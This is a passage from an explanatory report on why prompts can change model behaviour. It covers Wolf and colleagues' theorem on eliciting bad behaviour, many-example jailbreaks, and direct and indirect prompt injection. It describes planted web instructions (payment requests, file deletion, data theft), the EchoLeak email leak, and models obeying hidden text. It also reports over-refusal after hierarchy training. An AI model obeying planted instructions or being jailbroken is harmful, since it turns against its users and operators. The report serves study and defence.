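The first behaviour reaches even odds at about 21 examples, because its prior log-odds are −4.6 and 4.6² is about 21. The second starts at −9.2 and needs about 85. Making the behaviour a hundred times rarer therefore only quadruples the number of examples needed. To multiply that number by ten, a developer would have to lower the prior from 1% to about one in two million.

These ratios depend heavily on α. If examples never lost their value (α = 0), the rarer behaviour would take twice as many examples as the more common one. With α = 0.75, it would take sixteen times as many.

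The table also shows that tests with short prompts can be misleading. A developer who tried the rarer behaviour with 16 examples would see it once in 200 replies and might conclude that examples hardly affect it. Many-example jailbreaks, which use a long series of examples to overcome a model's refusals, rely on this gradual build-up of evidence.

Whoever runs the model can edit its activations to partly control how many examples it takes to change its behaviour. In the invented example, an edit that subtracts 2 from the log-odds raises the number of examples needed for the more common behaviour from 21 to about 43, and an edit that adds 2 lowers it to about 7. But Bigelow and colleagues found that very strong edits made the models answer at chance, however many examples the prompt contained.

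### The argument that some prompt will always work

If evidence can grow without limit, it can outweigh any prior above zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this thought into a theorem. It rests on the following premises, the last of which they leave implicit:

1. The probabilities that the model assigns to text are a mixture, P = w·P₋ + (1−w)·P₊. P₋ is a badly behaved component with a weight w above zero, and P₊ is a well-behaved one.
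2. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The average score of P₋ stays below some fixed negative number whatever the prompt.
3. The two components remain distinguishable. In text typical of P₋, each new sentence adds on average more than β to the log-odds in favour of P₋, however much text has gone before.
4. The user can enter any text, at any length.
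5. The user sees whatever the model writes.

From the first and third premises, a typical text of n sentences from P₋ moves the log-odds of the bad component from ln(w/(1−w)) to at least βn above that. With enough sentences, the log-odds pass any level one cares to name, and the model then behaves almost exactly like P₋. The theorem says that a suitable prompt exists with a length of

(1/β) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

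sentences, where ε is how close the model's average score must come to the limit for P₋. Because w appears inside a logarithm, making the bad component a million times rarer adds only 13.8/β sentences.

Nobody can extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues estimated the constants using stand-ins, such as a Llama chat model and a copy trained further to show the opposite behaviour. They found values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/w), which corresponds to a weight between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion, and 5 to 20 for β. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives one to seven sentences.

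The theorem also covers some common defences. If a developer puts a well-behaved system prompt first, the length at which a user's prompt is guaranteed to work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the assistant's polite refusals become evidence for P₊, so the user has to supply more text than in a single message. Generating n replies and showing only the best one adds just ln(n)/β sentences to the guaranteed length, or about 1.4 sentences for a thousand replies when β is 5.

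### Which premises hold

The paper's abstract extends the result to any behaviour with a "finite probability of being exhibited", which is broader than the theorem. Suppose a model ends one reply in a hundred with an insult, at random, whatever the conversation is about. Its insults have a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make them more frequent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model has no component that behaves badly throughout. A model's output can always be split mathematically into two parts, and Wolf and colleagues justify the split by the many sources of the training data. It is harder to satisfy the assumption that one of the parts keeps behaving badly after every prompt.

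Actual language models are rarely as unresponsive to context as this one. In the persona experiments, several models moved towards a character as examples of it accumulated, much as the theorem predicts. The mixture is therefore a reasonable approximation for personas and tones of voice, but less clearly so for a behaviour that no part of the training text displays consistently.

The assumption that every further sentence adds at least β can be weakened. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to cases where the difference between the components shrinks as a power of the length, similar to the slowdown that Bigelow's group measured. A sufficient prompt still exists in these cases, but it has to be longer. The conclusion fails if the evidence levels off completely. If examples could add at most 8 to the log-odds in total, the probability of a behaviour with a prior of 0.01% would never rise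 above 23%. Measurements that stop at 128 examples can't rule out such a limit for behaviours that are rare enough.

Wolf and colleagues note that limiting the length of users' messages could protect a model in theory, but they estimate that a prompt needs only a few sentences to change the model's behaviour. A limit short enough to prevent this would rule out most of the assistant's uses.

A filter outside the model is more promising. The theorem describes what the model writes, and a separate program that blocks bad replies can keep the user from seeing them even if the model's replies all come from P₋. Choosing the best of n replies is a much weaker defence because it always shows one of them, even if all n are bad. A filter also makes mistakes, and if it is a language model that reads the same conversation, a prompt might influence it too.

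The theorem also does not establish how hard it is to find a suitable prompt. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether a prompt of reasonable length can make a given transformer solve a given task is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this class quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But the proof concerns the worst case and uses a transformer built to encode a logic puzzle. Attackers need only one prompt that works on one real model, and it doesn't have to be the best. The trigger strings that Wallace and colleagues found by automated search show that finding one can be feasible.

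The theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad on average. A model that agrees to help with something harmful may still lack the knowledge to do it, or may refuse again in the following sentence. Wolf and colleagues say the approach could extend to paragraphs, with different values of w and β.

They also raise the possibility that safety training makes bad behaviour easier to prompt. β was about five times larger in a Llama model trained with human feedback than in one without that training. Such training may therefore make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to tell apart from good behaviour. Suppose it lowered w from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million, which quadruples ln(1/w), and raised β fivefold. The part of the prompt's length that depends on the prior would then shrink by a fifth. They present this as a conjecture, based on two behaviours and on stand-ins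 for the real components.

### Learning by gradient descent

According to a second account, a model does something like training while it reads the prompt. Dai, Sun and colleagues claim in the title of a 2022 paper, cited in *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), that language models "Implicitly Perform Gradient Descent". Gradient descent, the usual method of training, compares a model's predictions with the right answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

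A simple case shows how a transformer could imitate this without changing its weights. Take a rule that predicts a number y from a list of numbers x by multiplying each entry by a coefficient and adding up the results. Start with all the coefficients at zero and make one gradient step on the examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The prediction for a new x becomes

y = η × (y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x))

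where η is the size of the step and xᵢ·x measures how similar an earlier example is to the new case. This is a weighted sum of earlier answers, with more weight on the similar ones. An attention head also forms weighted sums of information from earlier tokens, so it can compute something very similar directly from the context. According to *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026), theoretical work by von Oswald and colleagues and by Akyürek and colleagues has shown that suitable transformers can carry out learning algorithms of this type.

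The Bayesian account describes what a good prediction from the examples would be, and the gradient descent account describes a procedure that might produce it, so the two conflict less than they seem to. In simple numerical problems, a few steps of gradient descent can come close to the Bayesian answer. The accounts differ on unfamiliar tasks, because a strict Bayesian model can never learn a concept to which it gives a prior of zero, while gradient descent can in principle fit a rule that appeared nowhere in training.

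Experiments have not settled whether the Bayesian or the gradient-descent account of in-context learning is right. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey, reports that transformers imitating a Bayesian predictor also generalised to kinds of functions they had not been trained on, which a strict reading of Xie and colleagues would not predict. But most of the evidence for gradient descent comes from linear problems, and showing that a transformer can run an algorithm does not show that a trained language model does. The Bayesian account is currently more useful for estimating how much context a change in behaviour takes, because it has produced a tested formula.

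### What a prompt cannot add

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) looked for limits on what prompts can do in the structure of the transformer in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. They studied prefix-tuning, in which a developer inserts optimised vectors in front of the user's text at every layer of the model. Any ordinary prompt has an equivalent prefix, though most prefixes have no equivalent in words. So if no prefix of a given length can make the model do a task, no prompt of that length can either.

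If A is the share of a head's attention that one token receives without the prefix, and the prefix takes a share q, the token's new share is

A′ = A × (1 − q)

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "cold", 30% to "soup" and 10% to other words. A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%. "Cold" still gets twice as much as "soup", and no prefix can change that ratio within the same layer. The prefix only shifts the layer's output in a direction that does not depend on the user's text. But changing the weights can make the head give "soup" the most attention.

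A prefix can be enough to select a skill the model already has. Petrov and colleagues trained a very small transformer on four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each, and adding two to each. Without a prefix, it performed each task about a quarter of the time. With the right prefix, it performed the chosen task at least 90% of the time.

Another model, trained only to sort numbers in ascending order, could not sort them in descending order with any trained prefix (0% accuracy), but retraining all its weights raised accuracy to 85%. The prefixes failed because the model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and they could not reverse that attention pattern.

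A prefix could combine skills the model already had. With one, a larger model trained on the four original tasks sorted numbers in ascending order and then added one, a combination it had never done before, with 93% accuracy. When the task was to count how often each number occurred, accuracy was 1%. Adjusting a small part of a similar model's weights raised accuracy on the counting task to 92%. This adjustment used no more trainable parameters than the failed prefix, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few.

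A related limit for ordinary text follows from counting. With a vocabulary of three words, there are 27 possible rules for answering one-word questions with one word, since each of the three questions can have any of three answers. A one-word prompt can select at most three of these rules, because there are only three such prompts. With a vocabulary of V words, there are V^V rules, so a prompt would have to be about V words long to single out any one of them, which is as long as a list of the answers.

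Yu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for general prompts. For some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can give every possible set of answers with the required accuracy, even with a different prompt for each set of answers. They also find that prompts much shorter than the answers usually can't make a model solve a long task that it fails without a prompt. When the prompt is far longer than the task, the model tends to copy the same answer from it for all questions with the same length and last token. A developer would regard this as a failure, but it might suit a manipulator who doesn't care what the user asked. The work is mainly theoretical, with only small experiments.

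Prior beliefs can also put a target out of reach even when they rule nothing out completely. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a predictor trained on coins of every possible bias, all equally common. The new task involves only two coins, say one that lands heads 20% of the time and another that does so 80% of the time. The best strategy is to decide quickly which of the two is in use. But a prompt made of coin flips can't convey that there are only two possibilities, because it can only concentrate the predictor's belief around a single bias. Optimised vectors improved the predictions but did not make them optimal.

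### How firm these limits are

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) qualifies the claim about attention. It reports that prefixes significantly change attention patterns in large models, especially when the prefixes are long. This is partly compatible with the earlier proof, which allows a prefix to take attention away from the text and to alter the patterns in later layers by affecting earlier ones. But it undermines the view that fixed attention patterns explain why prefix-tuning performs poorly in practice, because the prefixes in these experiments changed the patterns and still performed badly.

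These limits can disappear if the prompt is made of vectors instead of words and the model is suitable. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) summarises a proof that some pretrained transformers can approximate any continuous function on sequences if they receive the right prefix. Hsu and Lai (2026) go further in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showing that one layer of attention with random, untrained weights can approximate a very broad class of functions. In their construction, the prompt supplies all the information about the function, and the layer only averages the function's known values near the point in question.

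Such results don't help a person who can only type text. They also show only that a suitable network exists, or assume an idealised one, while a user has a particular model whose weights are already set. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a fixed one-layer transformer cannot reproduce some data sets, whatever optimised vectors are used as the prompt.

Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far the toy experiments carry over to large models. A large model has learned so many skills that few tasks are completely new to it. They predicted that even a large number of translated sentences in a prompt would probably fail to teach a model to translate into a language it had never seen. Bigelow and colleagues cite reports from other researchers, including Google's Gemini team, of models learning a new language from context. These reports count against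 the prediction, but perhaps not against the theory, since a model that knows a hundred languages could combine what it knows about grammar with the vocabulary in its prompt.

A prompt can also supply facts the model lacks, so prompting is limited far more by missing skills than by missing facts. A model that has never read a company's price list can quote from it once the list is in the context, because it can already look up a price.

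Wolf's theorem and Petrov's experiments are therefore compatible. Context can make a behaviour the model still has more likely, but it has much more difficulty creating one whose components are absent. Petrov and colleagues infer that if prompts mostly bring out existing skills, successful jailbreaks indicate that safety training has hidden the undesirable skills without removing them from the weights. Removing such a skill completely would protect against prompts that depend on it, but could also damage useful abilities, since writing a threatening letter takes largely the same skills as writing a firm one.

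### Whether newer training weakens the effect

The persona experiments used versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that had already been trained to follow instructions, and examples still changed their answers, so such training does not remove the effect. Bigelow and colleagues did not run the same test on the models before that training, so the experiments can't show whether it weakened the effect. The larger Llama model needed fewer examples than the smaller one, so greater capability alone offers no protection.

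Other recent evidence is indirect. In 2026, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to be much better at ranking conflicting instructions, but a series of examples contains no instructions to rank. *ContextEcho* showed that some recent models still drift in long coding sessions, but it did not measure how the drift grows with the number of examples.

In the formula for log-odds, training could lower b, so that a behaviour starts out rarer, or it could lower γ or raise α, so that each further example counts for less. A test without examples would detect only a change in b. In the invented example above, however, halving γ raises the number of examples needed for even odds from 21 to about 85, the same effect as making the behaviour a hundred times rarer. To tell these changes apart, a laboratory would have to give the same series of prompts, from no examples to several hundred, to one model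 before and after its safety training.

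## Prompt injection: when data is obeyed as instructions

In the persona experiments, it took a series of examples to change a model's answers. A single sentence can have as much effect if the model treats it as an instruction, because developers have trained assistants to follow instructions. Prompt injection exploits this training with text from an untrusted source, which the model obeys as if it were an instruction from the developer or user. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

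### How it differs from jailbreaking and data poisoning

| | Who writes the text | Whom it works against | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | the user | the company that trained the model | no |
| Direct prompt injection | the user | the operator of an application | no |
| Indirect prompt injection | a third party, such as the owner of a web page | usually the user, often the operator too | no |
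| Data poisoning | anyone whose text gets into the training data | the developer and all later users | yes |

Suppose a company runs a translation service, and its system prompt tells the model to translate whatever the user enters. A user who gets the model to write a school essay instead has used direct prompt injection, but not a jailbreak, since nobody trained the model to refuse essays. If the same user gets it to explain how to build a bomb, that is both direct prompt injection and a jailbreak. If an honest user submits a web page for translation and a line on the page makes the model insert an advertisement, that is indirect prompt injection.

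The same line could also poison a future model if a developer collects the page as training data.

Some sources use these terms differently. Google describes direct injection as a user "jailbreaking" a chatbot, which merges the first two rows of the table. David C defines prompt injection by the programmer's mistake of putting trusted instructions and untrusted content in one prompt, then relying on the answer as if a firm boundary separated them.

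### From a translation prompt to web pages

According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the security company Preamble privately reported the problem to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 under the name "command injection". It became public on 11 September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted a prompt that asked a model to translate some text. The text included a line telling the model to disregard that task, and the model obeyed. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison published an analysis and proposed the name "prompt injection". He took it from SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a website form and the database runs them.

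Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro studied such attacks systematically later in 2022. They distinguished attacks that replace an application's task with another from attacks that get the model to reveal its prompt. Users carried out the second kind when they extracted confidential instructions from Bing's Sydney. In both kinds, the attacker is the person typing, so the damage falls mostly on whoever runs the application.

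In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't have to use the application. They placed instructions in material that a model would retrieve while working for somebody else, and demonstrated this attack, called indirect prompt injection, on Bing's chat mode and other systems. Unlike the users who manipulated Tay, an indirect attacker doesn't have to write to the model and only needs to publish a page or send an email that it later retrieves.

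The danger grew as companies connected models to mailboxes, files and payment systems. Willison later named three conditions that together make an assistant especially dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, met all three. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Copilot leak internal files without the recipient clicking anything. Rijo calls this case, known as EchoLeak, the first "industrial-scale casualty", which seems too strong. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft fixed the flaw and there were no reports of anyone exploiting it.

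### A summary in verse

A harmless invented example shows how indirect injection works. A bakery's web page lists its opening hours and rules for ordering cakes. As a joke, the owner has added a line, in white text on a white background, asking any AI that reads the page to write in rhyme. A customer asks an assistant to summarise the page.

1. The assistant's model reads the request and produces a tool call, which is a piece of text that tells the surrounding software to fetch the page.
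2. The software downloads the page and strips out the formatting. The white letters were invisible to people because of their colour, and that information is now gone. The owner's joke looks like any other sentence on the page.
3. The software puts the text into the context as a tool result, after the system prompt and the customer's message.
4. The model assigns probabilities to the first word of its reply. Without the hidden line, a rhyming summary would be extremely unlikely. The line makes it more likely, because in the model's training a request for rhyme usually led to rhyme.
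5. If the first few words drawn begin a verse, they become part of the context, and the model will probably continue in verse to the end.

The customer then reads a poem about cake orders and doesn't know why. The owner had the right to write anything on the bakery's page, but not to decide how someone else's assistant writes. If the customer had asked for a summary in whatever style the page suggested, the same poem would have been a correct answer.

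Usually the fourth step fails, and the customer gets ordinary prose. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) tested this with 100 different injections they had found on real web pages. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages and checked each answer by hand. When the models received plain text, as in the bakery example, they followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs. When they received the page's HTML code, which can reveal that a line is hidden, the rate was 1.1%. Part of that drop occurred because a fifth of the HTML runs failed altogether, mostly because the page was too long for the model's context window.

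In six runs, a model warned the user about the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

### Cases that test the definition

Suppose the bakery's page falsely claims that the shop has won a national prize, and the assistant repeats this in its summary. This is not prompt injection, because the assistant used the page as data, as the customer wanted. It may still be manipulation in the wider sense used here, because the false claim defeated the customer's purpose of getting accurate information. Checking the claim against another source would help, but making the assistant better at obeying the right people would not.

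A formula makes the distinction more exact, although it does not settle every case. Let f be the model's output, I the instructions, D the data and A the planted text. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, define a successful injection of instructions as one where

f(I, D + A) ≈ f(I + A, D)

This means the model responds to A in the data almost as it would if A were in the instructions. The request for verse meets this condition, but the false prize might too, because a user who mentions the prize in the request may get the same summary as one whose assistant read about it on the page. The definition must therefore also require that A tell the model what to do, not merely what is true.

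A sentence's grammar doesn't determine whether it works as a claim or an instruction. "Summaries of this page are always in verse" is a statement, but a model that then writes its summary in verse has treated it as an order. Khodayari and colleagues found one website with 541 planted texts that combine a claim that the page is the authoritative source on its subject with an instruction for the model to distrust all other sources.

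Requests openly addressed to AI readers are harder to judge because some are useful. Google found site owners who ask AI tools to add context to their summaries, such as advice to check the facts, and it counts these requests as benign. Their good intent makes them less objectionable, but if an assistant adds the advice because the page contains the request, this is still injection by the definition used here, like Daniel's friendly request for a confirmation email.

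Other instructions on a page have authority because following them is part of what the user asked for. Someone who tells an assistant to fill in a visa form wants it to follow the form's instruction to write dates with the day first. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, call such instructions "aligned" because they serve the same goal as higher-priority instructions, here the user's. An instruction on the same form to upload the applicant's bank password would not be aligned, even though it comes from the same author.

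Some employers put a line in their application forms asking any AI to include a certain word, so they can recognise automated applications. If an applicant's assistant obeys, it works against its user, the applicant. The employer has a fair interest in knowing who filled in the form, but no authority over the applicant's software. This therefore meets the definition of injection, which doesn't require the employer to have done anything wrong.

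A stranger may send an email that an assistant mistakes for one from the user's manager. If the user has told the assistant to carry out the manager's requests and it carries out the stranger's, this is prompt injection, because the assistant has given untrusted text the authority of a trusted source. If the user only asked who had written that day, the assistant gives a false answer but hasn't followed any instruction from the stranger. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues reported that corrupting the facts an agent relies on can redirect it without any planted instruction, and they class this too as indirect prompt injection.

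### What people have planted on the web

Two security teams published surveys of real injections in the same week of April 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Its team searched for phrases typical of injections, had the model Gemini judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the phrase matches were false alarms from articles about prompt injection.

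The genuine cases ranged from jokes to malice. Some site owners wanted assistants to change their tone, and others wanted them to recommend a business over its competitors. One tried to trap AI readers on a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data. Several other pages contained commands to delete a user's files, which Google thought were unlikely to work. Most of the malicious cases looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and hardly any used the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

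Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 2,500 cases to 3,300, or from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. Two were attempts to get money. One gave instructions for completing a $5,000 PayPal payment, and the other tried to send donations to a payment link. Another page contained a command, visible to human readers, to delete what may have been a backup folder.

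Sewani presents all ten as attacks, but several look milder. One site had instructions for AI summaries to credit its author and mention cows repeatedly. A notice on another said that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, and suggested writing a poem about corn instead. Its owner was probably objecting to AI readers and having some fun with them. A page that requested a secret key also mentioned a "flag", which is what players look for in hacking contests, so it may have been a puzzle. Sewani writes that every case ends with a real action by an agent, but gives no example of an agent obeying.

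Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* points out that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani does infer "organized tooling" from identical wording on different sites, but people also copy jokes and server settings from one another without being organised. Khodayari and colleagues' much larger collection makes the inference doubtful, because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections and the most common ones merely asked for random numbers or stories.

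Their study is also the only one of the three with a usable count. They searched about half of the Common Crawl archive for October 2025, some 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 typical phrases, and added results from two search engines for internet servers. About half of the matches were real injections, 15,387 in all. One injection can have more than one purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Websites |
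|---|---|---|
| disrupting AI systems, mostly with nonsense output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| promoting a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| stealing data | 13 | 10 |

In the Common Crawl part of the collection, which gives the best estimate for the open web, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. Site operators had planted 81% of these injections on their own pages, and visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%. Most injections on the web are therefore attempts by site owners to deter the companies that collect their pages. About two-thirds of the affected pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier already had an injection then.

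All three surveys search public pages for known phrases, so they miss attacks that are worded differently or sent in private messages. An attacker who wants a company's files would email the instructions to that company, as in the EchoLeak demonstration, and would have no reason to post them on a public page.

The success rates in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment also come from untargeted attempts. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a Forcepoint laboratory test in which hidden text written for one unprotected email summariser worked every time. Forcepoint sells protection and so has an interest in such a result, but the contrast is plausible because an attacker who can practise on a system will do better than a prankster addressing every AI at once.

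### Training models to rank their sources

In 2024, a team at OpenAI led by Eric Wallace, who had earlier led the search for trigger strings, proposed an "instruction hierarchy". The team argued that models were vulnerable because they gave a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system message first, then the user's messages, and then text from tools and web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones.

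For compatible instructions, they had a model split a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into its parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to give the same answer as if the whole request had come from the top. For incompatible ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the planted text. With x for the context without the planted text a, θ₀ for a model's weights before this training and θ for the weights after it, the goal is roughly

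p(y | x + a; θ) ≈ p(y | x; θ₀)

In the bakery example, the hidden line should not change how likely the model is to summarize the page in prose. The difficult training examples came from a second model, which was rewarded whenever an instruction it had planted in search results confused the first.

Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack deliberately left out of the training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than a browser. Merely describing the ranking in the system message was much less effective. General ability did not suffer, but the model became more likely to refuse harmless messages that resembled attacks.

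Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as incompatible. This protects the bakery's customer, but an assistant that really ignored all instructions on web pages couldn't fill in the visa form, a further drawback that these tests were not designed to measure. The researchers acknowledge the simplification and say their models were probably still vulnerable to strong attacks.

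Later work, including Guo and colleagues' training of GPT-5-Mini described earlier, has refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and weights mistakes by severity, so training penalises a model more for letting a tool result override the platform's safety rules than for confusing two low levels.

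A ranking is useful only if the software labels each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labeling as a separate security requirement, because a model trained to trust privileged labels will give more weight to any text that carries one. If an application copies a web page into the system message, it gives the page's author the highest rank, and a model better trained to follow the ranking is more likely to obey instructions in the page.

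Even with correct labels, training produces what Rijo calls "a preference, not a partition". The model becomes less likely to obey a stranger, but it may still do so, and the theorem on bad components gives some reason to expect that a suitable text could restore its obedience.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A developer can limit what happens when someone fools the model, instead of making it harder to fool. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use, and rely on ordinary software to restrict those tools. One rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav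 Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, while a model reads email from strangers, it should not be able to do anything a stranger may not do.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, puts a similar idea into practice. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of the team lunch in Daniel's latest email and add it to the calendar. CaMeL divides the work between two models:

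1. The first model sees the user's request but never the email. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch Daniel's latest email, extract a date from it, and create a calendar entry.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it reaches the second step, it passes the email to another model, which can read text but can't use any tools. That model returns a date.
3. The software records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each use of a tool, it checks these records against rules that the developer has written. A date from an email may go into the user's own calendar, for example, but the contents of a private file may not go to an unknown address without the user's approval.

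If Daniel's email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the second model may well be fooled, but that has no effect on the inbox because the program has no forwarding step and nothing in the email can add one. The main advantage of this protection over the instruction hierarchy is that it doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is or how well the model is trained.

The protection covers actions but not everything the user reads. The second model could still return the wrong date. If the user had asked for a summary of the bakery's page, the model that read the page could still write the summary in verse, because the software that checks the rules doesn't distinguish a poem from a plain summary.

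Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of office, travel and banking tasks for assistants. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an assistant without the defence. The loss is modest, but it falls on requests whose steps depend on text the first model isn't allowed to see. For example, if a user says "do whatever is on the to-do list in this document", the first model can't write the program in advance. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the software asks for approval too often, users will start approving without looking.

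A defence can reduce an agent's usefulness much more than this. The Hacker News reports that in Choi and colleagues' tests, one defence that tracks the origin of every piece of data stopped all of their attacks, but agents using it finished only about a third of their ordinary tasks. That figure and CaMeL's 77% come from different experiments, so the difference between them doesn't show that one design is better. But it suggests that a developer should measure how much a defence hurts performance on the tasks an assistant will actually do.

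Simpler measures can reduce the risk further, but they don't guarantee protection. Developers can clearly mark external text as data. They can also log failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right. David C warns against simply blocking known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction.

### Whether the problem can be solved

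David C argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be, because a language model, unlike a database, has no separate channel for data. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites everywhere depended on databases that few had protected. David C fears the same delay between the discovery of the flaw and the peak of attacks with language models.

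Some developers agree. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Willison adds that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is practically worthless in security, because an attacker will keep looking for the remaining 1% and needs to succeed only once.

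Failure rates, however, have fallen quickly. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. VentureBeat compared the major developers' safety documents for models released up to May 2026 and found that Anthropic tested injection in four settings, while OpenAI gave a single score for one setting and Google published no injection benchmark. The table below combines Anthropic's results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a second VentureBeat article, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security firm that tests AI systems.

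| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | writing code | 200 | 0% |
| | operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | the same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

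The number of attempts matters as much as the model. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in 38% of cases (1 − 0.953¹⁰), and at least one of a hundred in 99%. The actual figures are lower, especially for a hundred attempts, which suggests that some attacks fail on this model however often they are repeated. Even so, the success rate rose from under 5% for one attempt to nearly two-thirds for a hundred.

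How often prompt injection succeeds also depends on the setting, so a single failure rate is a poor guide to any particular product. Opus 4.6 never failed in the coding test, but attacks eventually succeeded most of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks through tools and external content.

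In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent had succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic had reported that 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 in a browser succeeded against the model alone, and 1.4% with improved safeguards, when an automated attacker adapted its method and had 100 attempts per scenario. The progress looks real, but zero successful attacks in 129 randomly sampled scenarios would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. Anthropic also chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and future attackers will look for cases the tests left out.

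Tests by outsiders have produced much worse results, though on other systems. Rijo reports that StakeBench, a benchmark published in June 2026, ran 3,168 attacks on two web shopping agents, and that indirect injections succeeded 42% to 68% of the time. In some cases, the shopper still got an acceptable recommendation while the agent quietly passed over a competing seller. A test that checks only for stolen data or forbidden actions would count this as a successful defence.

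The two sides are partly answering different questions. David C argues that no one can guarantee a model's behaviour, and no failure rate measured on a finite list of attacks can refute that. Anthropic's figures show that attacks are becoming harder, which is compatible with David C's argument. Whether that is enough depends on who is attacking and what the agent can do.

Suppose a company's assistants read 10,000 web pages a day and can only write summaries. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection and models follow 1.6% of them, the company should expect one to succeed about every two years, and it will probably be nonsense or a joke. Now suppose a thief targets a thousand companies whose assistants can read private files and send email, and tries each one 15 times. At the 2.0% rate that Gray Swan measured for Opus 5, about twenty of those companies would lose data. The first company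 can accept its risk, but the others need to limit what their assistants can send and to whom. If those limits would make an assistant useless, David C advises that the job may not be a good one for a language model.

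## Inputs that are stored: memory, feedback and retraining

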